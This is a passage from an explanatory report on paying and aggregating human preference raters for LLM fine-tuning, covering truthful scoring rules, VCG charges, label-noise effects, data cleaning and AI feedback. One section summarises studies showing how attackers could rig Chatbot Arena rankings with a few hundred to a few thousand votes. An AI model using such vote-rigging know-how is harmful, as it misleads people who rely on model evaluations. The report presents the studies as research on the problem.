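Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use a rater's record instead. In each round, raters report the probability that one answer is better than another. The company combines the reports into a weighted average, trains the model and later learns from its customers which answer they preferred. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

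1 − α × average squared error

where the error is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, recorded as 1 or 0. The number α determines how quickly inaccurate raters lose weight.

If a rater correctly believes that the longer answer has a 70% chance of being preferred, reporting 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30. With five raters and 100 rounds, the researchers' formula sets α at about 0.12. After those 100 rounds, an honest rater can expect about three times as much weight as one who exaggerated in every round.

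Hao and Duan prove that raters maximise their total weight over all rounds by reporting honestly, and that the company's predictions become nearly as accurate as those of the best single rater. The company's total excess error relative to that rater grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the average excess per round.

The guarantee of honesty assumes that raters want weight for its own sake. A rater who wants to change the model could build up weight with honest reports, then misreport on a subject they care about. The assumption that raters want weight for its own sake also explains why Hao and Duan call the median untruthful. Their raters want the company to pick their own report as the median, whereas the five raters in the earlier example care about the final score.

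An honest rater with unusual tastes would also lose influence. If customers prefer the longer answer 70% of the time and this rater reports a personal preference of 30%, the expected squared error is 0.37.

The test was a simulation in which a program generated the raters' preferences about summaries of Reddit posts. The excess error per round fell over time under the new scheme, but not under averaging or the median.

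In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) apply the idea to questions with checkable answers, such as whether a road is congested, which sensors can later confirm. They acknowledge that ordinary MTurk tasks have no such check.

### Charging for influence

A company could also let people influence the model but charge them for the benefit others lose as a result. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups, such as hospitals with different specialties, that share the cost of one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The provider trains the language model to maximise the groups' total benefit, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

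Without charges, a group can nearly always gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that sees some value in every possible answer, but likes some more than others, can always gain by pretending to value its least favourite less. To prevent this, the provider charges each group the difference between what the other groups could have gained without it and what they gain with it. Economists call this a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment.

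Suppose Ana and Ben are two such groups, and each point of benefit is worth a dollar. Leaving out the penalty for changing the model, Ana's choices are:

| Ana's report | Style chosen | Value to Ana | Charge to Ana | What Ana has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Balanced | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Pretends to dislike detail | Terse | $75 | $50 | $25 |

Ben would have chosen the balanced style anyway, so Ana pays nothing if she is honest. If she lies, she pays $50, the amount Ben loses. Sun and colleagues prove that honesty is each group's best choice whatever the others report, and that an honest group never loses by taking part.

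They tested the charges on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without charges, a group benefited from exaggerating its size or its preferences, but charges made honesty the best strategy in every case they reported. The tests involved no people and only two simple ways of misreporting.

The exact charges require an extra training run for each group, so treating 40 raters as separate groups would take 40 extra runs. The provider can save money by using intermediate versions of the model from the main training run, but this no longer strictly guarantees honesty. It can also stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may produce negative charges, so the provider would have to pay the group.

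A company that employs raters would have to deduct the charges from their wages. It could add the same base pay for everyone without weakening the incentive to be honest, but honest raters would still earn different amounts. For example, Ben would pay $25, because without him the company would have chosen the terse style, which is worth $25 more to Ana. The company would also need to know how much money the model's behaviour is worth to each rater, and choices between two answers do not reveal that.

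### Evidence that people try to steer systems

Researchers have shown that voters could manipulate a public ranking of language models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used past votes to simulate attacks on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site now called Arena. The researchers found that an attacker who could usually recognise a model's answers could change that model's rank with roughly a thousand votes if the site had no defences against bots. Pushing the fourth-placed model down one place took 163 votes, while raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) also tested attacks on historical votes rather than on the live site.

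These studies show that manipulation is possible, but in a note in the first paper, from January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. The site already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it was adding a login. Attempts may also have gone unnoticed.

There is better evidence that people adapt their feedback when they want to influence what an algorithm shows them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, ran a randomised experiment in which 750 people listened to songs on a custom music player. Participants who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. Telling only half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations also changed behaviour, which makes it less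 likely that people were simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants described steering their recommendations on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked so that the algorithm would not suggest too many similar ones.

These people were shaping their own recommendations, so they received all the benefit. A preference rater usually supplies only a small share of the labels for a model that millions of others may use, so the temptation to steer it may be weaker. But in a project like WebGPT, where five people produced half the data, each could have had considerable influence.

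Hao and Duan also mention MTurk workers who lie in screening questions and weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain. The workers wanted access to better-paid tasks, and forecasters may exaggerate to avoid blame for unexpected rain, so neither case clearly involves someone trying to steer a shared system.

Nobody appears to have documented a paid rater misreporting preferences to change a language model. A company could look for this by adapting the music experiment, telling a random half of its raters that their labels will train a model and the other half that the labels are for a survey, then comparing their choices on the same pairs. More extreme or one-sided choices in the first group would suggest that some raters were trying to influence the model.

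## How much does rater effort change the trained model?

A bonus for careful work makes sense only if the extra care improves the trained model more than spending the same money elsewhere would. Researchers have studied how errors in preference data affect a model, mostly by adding errors to existing datasets. Those experiments involve no raters or pay, so the link between their results and rater effort comes from theory.

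### What random carelessness costs

Suppose 55% of careful raters prefer the shorter of two answers, 5 percentage points above an even split. In the effort model of Liu and colleagues, if raters take care over only 80% of items (η = 0.8), that margin falls to 4 points. For pairs this close, the measured share has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of labels.

| Labels | Expected lead | Standard error | Lead divided by standard error |
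|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 careful labels | 5 points | 1.6 points | 3.2 |
| 1,000 labels at η = 0.8 | 4 points | 1.6 points | 2.5 |
| 640 careful labels | 5 points | 2.0 points | 2.5 |

The 1,000 labels at η = 0.8 are therefore worth about 640 careful ones. In general, n labels are worth η²n careful labels. If the company could find and delete the 200 coin flips, it would have 800 careful labels left. Because it doesn't know which ones to delete, it loses the equivalent of another 160 careful labels.

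Raising η to 0.9 makes the 1,000 labels worth 810, the same gain as buying 27% more labels at the old level of care (0.81/0.64 ≈ 1.27).

The loss is larger on clear pairs. Where careful raters split 90 to 10, 1,000 labels at η = 0.8 measure the strength of the preference only as precisely as 390 careful labels, because careful labels nearly all agree and a few coin flips add a lot of variation. But the company needs few labels on such pairs to see which answer is better.

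Theory about training gives the same rule. A coin flip differs from a careful label half the time, so carelessness at level η reverses a share ε = (1 − η)/2 of the labels. At η = 0.8, that is 10%. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved that for one training method the error is at most proportional to

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters the method fits. Since 1 − 2ε equals η, keeping this limit constant requires n to grow in proportion to 1/η². Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, found that the number of labels needed grows at least this fast for a family of methods that includes direct preference optimization, when the model does not separate the preferred and rejected answers clearly.

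### A bonus or more labels?

Let w be the full cost of one label and b the extra cost per label of a bonus and the checks it requires. If the bonus raises care from η₀ to η₁, it is cheaper than buying more labels when

b/w < (η₁/η₀)² − 1

Suppose a company is buying 100,000 labels at $2 each, and a bonus would raise η from 0.8 to 0.9. The bonus averages 30 cents a label, and repeating some pairs to measure care adds another 10 cents. With the bonus, the company pays $240,000 for labels that are as useful as 81,000 careful ones. Without it, the company would need about 126,600 labels to get the same value, which would cost $253,000. The bonus therefore saves about $13,000, and it is worthwhile as long as the bonus and the checks together cost less than 53 cents a label.

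The same rule suggests that the bonus in the wheelchair experiment by Laux and colleagues was not worth the money. In the effort model, the bonus raised η from 56.4% to 60.2%, which is equivalent to collecting 14% more labels. If base pay was £6 an hour, the bonus cost more than four times as much as the base pay.

The cost w should include the vendor's fee and the cost of writing prompts and generating answers, which make extra labels more expensive. But extra labels can cover new prompts, unlike more care on the old ones. When a dataset is already large, neither more labels nor more care may change the model much. For example, if doubling the data would add 2 points to a reward model's accuracy, 27% more labels would add about 0.7 points.

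### Experiments with added noise

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) reported an early set of experiments on wrong labels. They used T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, on summaries and dialogue, and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true preferences. They made a share of the labels wrong, trained the language model directly on the labels, and measured how often its answers beat those it gave before this training.

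When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each 10-point increase in wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of labels were wrong but made it worse at 50%, when the labels were random.

Even careful raters disagree, so not all label noise comes from low effort. If careful labels always matched the reference, 40% noise would mean that raters took care over only a fifth of items (η = 0.2). If careful labels differ from the reference 25% of the time, the same noise means that raters took care over two-fifths of items (η = 0.4). At that 25% rate, raising η from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the noise only from 30% to 27.5%.

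*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) comes closer to the coin-flip model because it replaced a share of a reward model's training labels with arbitrary ones instead of reversing them. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models choose the better answer, accuracy was 84.3% with no labels replaced, 80.4% with a quarter replaced, 75.7% with half replaced and 53.2%, close to chance, with all replaced. Between no labels and a quarter replaced, accuracy fell by about 1.6 points for every 10 points of lost care.

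The effect of rater effort also depends on what raters are labeling. Im and Li trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on statements that did or did not express a trait, and reversed up to half the labels. Accuracy fell less for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions", because the model's internal representations separated the statements about trades more clearly. The reversed labels reduced accuracy least in a version already trained to follow instructions and most in a smaller model. Rater care therefore probably matters most for distinctions that the model doesn't yet represent well.

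### How real errors differ from added ones

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard way to add noise, which is to swap the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of pairs, so that every pair has the same chance of an error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that real disagreement is more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a reversed label depend on the prompt and the two answers.

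This matters for effort because raters have the most to gain by skimming long pairs. Suppose they take care over 95% of short pairs and 50% of long ones, and the dataset contains equal numbers of both. They then take care over 72.5% of pairs overall, but by the η² rule, the labels on short pairs keep 90% of their value and those on long pairs keep only 25%. An experiment that spread the same number of errors evenly would not show this difference.

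Researchers also add noise to data that already contains some. Im and Li avoided Anthropic's preference dataset for this reason, citing an estimate that 25 to 30% of its labels were noisy. Finally, researchers swap labels at random regardless of who supplied them, while real carelessness is concentrated in certain raters, which makes it easier to find.

### Errors that lean the same way

Systematic rater errors can create a preference that careful raters don't have, while random errors weaken existing ones. Suppose careful raters have no overall preference for longer answers, but on 10% of items a hurried rater picks the longer one. Longer answers then win 55% of the labels. With 100 labels, the standard error is 5 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. With 10,000 labels, it is half a point, and a reward model will reliably learn to favor longer answers. Collecting more of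 these labels doesn't remove the 5-point bias, so even a very large set measures the preference for length no more accurately, on average, than 100 careful labels would.

The budget rule doesn't apply to systematic errors, because extra labels from the same raters repeat them. A badly designed bonus can turn random errors into systematic ones. Pay per comparison rewards any shortcut, but adding a bonus for consistency rewards raters more for always choosing the longer answer than for flipping a coin. A bonus for agreement can replace random errors with guesses about what the majority will choose. In both cases, measured quality rises while the data may get worse.

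Experiments have barely tested this comparison. Gao and colleagues found that three types of noise did similar harm at the same noise rate, but none favoured a surface feature such as length. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested both random reversals and a bias towards shorter answers on Pythia-2.8B, but did so to evaluate a new training method, which was more accurate than existing ones under both kinds of noise. Some consistent errors may also be harmless. For example, a consistent error in how strongly raters state their preferences need not change which answer they prefer. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a "systematic shift" in the labels left accuracy on a second test, RM-Bench, between 64.7% and 67.3%.

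### Checking the 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix supports a lower figure. They used ratings from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50.

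Using only the more consistent half of raters, instead of all of them, changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%). Using only the less consistent half changed 11 (7.3%). The published figure of 18.7% appears to add the two together, but only the 17 changes result from filtering out inconsistent raters. Similarly, the reported 13-point shift in average ratings is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

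The measure of inconsistency has problems too. The researchers called raters inconsistent if their scores varied a lot across prompts on the same theme, compared with their scores in general. A careful rater who scored a mild question about self-harm low and a dangerous one high could look inconsistent. Li and colleagues had also chosen many borderline prompts, on which verdicts change easily.

The less consistent raters tended to judge prompts as less harmful, so removing them raises the average harm rating as well as changing the amount of noise. But these were harm ratings, not preference labels, and nobody trained a model on the filtered data. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

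### Filtering and weighting raters

A company that knows who supplied each label can remove careless raters or give their labels less weight. Suppose one group of raters labels 90% of its items carefully, another labels 30% carefully, and each group supplies 500 labels on close pairs. The table applies the η² rule.

| What the company does | Value in careful labels |
|---|---|
| Pools all the labels equally | 360 |
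| Removes the careless group | 405 |
| Weights each label in proportion to the rater's η | 450 |
| Pays a bonus that raises the careless group to 60%, then pools equally | 563 |

Throwing away half the labels improves the data in this example. More generally, adding a rater to an equally weighted pool helps only if that rater is at least half as careful as the average. Weighting raters by care is better than removing the careless ones, because even they supply some information. The bonus produces the most value but costs money, while weighting is free once the company has measured each rater's care.

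Measuring differences this large takes fairly few repeated labels. If careful raters give the same label on 90% of repeated pairs, about 33 repeats separate these two groups with a 5% risk of error in each direction. However, weighting raters by consistency has the same weaknesses as the consistency check itself. A rater who always picks the longer answer would get the highest weight, because their labels would never change between repeats.

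### Filtering the labels

Public datasets rarely make it possible to check each rater, so most published methods filter individual labels instead. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs with a large gap between the two answers' scores. This helped when errors were concentrated on pairs with similar scores, even though it could discard more than half the data. It didn't help with purely random errors, which are equally common whether the scores are close or far apart.

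*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) gives the fullest comparison, testing 13 cleaning methods. In one, six public reward models voted on each label. The researchers removed or reversed the labels that most of the six disagreed with, then trained Llama3-8B on the result. A separate reward model scored the trained model's answers, where higher scores are better.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Disputed labels removed | Disputed labels reversed |
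|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing disputed labels helped on all four datasets, while reversing them did harm on three. This may be because reversing a correct label adds an error, whereas removing it only loses information. The scores may overstate the method's benefit, because reward models both cleaned the data and judged the results. However, GPT-4o, an AI model acting as a second judge, rated the answers after removal as equal or better in 65 to 77% of comparisons. The method also cannot distinguish careless labels from honest minority preferences, so a company that wants to represent minority preferences too would lose information it had paid for.

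Collecting more labels on each pair would show which disagreements are real, but it would be expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that measuring the split on one fairly close pair to within 10 points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on the confidence required. At η = 0.8, the upper figure rises to about 150. They instead train a first reward model and drop the pairs with a small score gap, which improved the final reward models on Anthropic's data. This filtering removes the close pairs on which raters' opinions differ most.

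### Training methods that tolerate noise

Another option is to keep every label and change the training. For each pair, Chowdhury and colleagues' method replaces the usual loss, which measures how badly the model fits the label, with

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.1, this is 1.125 times the first loss minus 0.125 times the second. Errors then cancel out on average. In the earlier example about beds, where carelessness reduced a 90% preference to 74%, the correction would bring the score gap from 1.05 back up to 2.20, given enough data.

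The method doesn't restore the information lost to labeling errors. The error bound still contains the factor 1/(1 − 2ε), so 1,000 labels at η = 0.8 still carry about as much information as 640 careful ones on close pairs. The method also needs the error rate, which the researchers estimate by trying several values and checking the results. It outperformed ordinary training in their tests on film reviews and on Anthropic's data, but the labels in those tests were reversed at random, as the formula assumes.

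Newer methods assess each pair separately. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or effectively a tie. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 5 to 30% of labels reversed, it did better than the other methods at every noise level. A company can combine such methods with incentives, but like filtering, they can mistake honest minority views for errors.

### Replacing raters with AI

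The budget rule makes AI feedback look attractive. If an AI label costs 2 cents and a fully careful human label costs $2, the AI gives equal value for money even if it is only as informative as a rater who takes care over a tenth of items. In figures collected by Gao and colleagues, AI judges disagreed with one benchmark's reference labels 15 to 34% of the time, compared with 19 to 37% for crowdworkers.

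This comparison treats all errors as random. But a single AI judge tends to repeat the same errors across the dataset, so buying more of its labels doesn't average them out. In Yeh and Li's tests, using GPT-4o alone to remove doubtful labels lowered the score on HelpSteer2 from 6.51 to 5.66. Where cheap AI labels are good enough, a company has little reason to pay people a bonus for the same information. Paying people to label carefully is easier to justify on questions where the AI is biased, or where the company wants to know what people themselves prefer.

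### From pay to the trained model

Liu and colleagues say it is unclear exactly how label quality affects the trained model, and they use Gao and colleagues' results to illustrate this. None of these studies measures how one pay scheme affects both the labels and the trained model, because the noise experiments start with finished labels and the bonus experiments don't train a model on the labels they collect.

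Combining results from separate studies gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a bonus raised care as much as in the wheelchair experiment, the share of reversed labels would fall from 21.8% to 19.9%. At the rate Gao and colleagues found for low noise, the trained model's win rate would rise by less than 2 points. The reward-model results in *Beyond Binary Preferences* imply an accuracy gain of about 0.7 points. These estimates combine results from an experiment on photographs of doorways with results from a small, older language model, and they assume that the bonus introduces no systematic error.

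A company could measure how rater pay affects the trained model by paying two random groups of raters differently to label the same pairs, then training a model on each group's labels. It would need a large set of test pairs with trusted labels and several training runs per group. Even with 2,000 test pairs, the standard error of a reward model's accuracy would be about 1 percentage point, which is larger than the expected gain.
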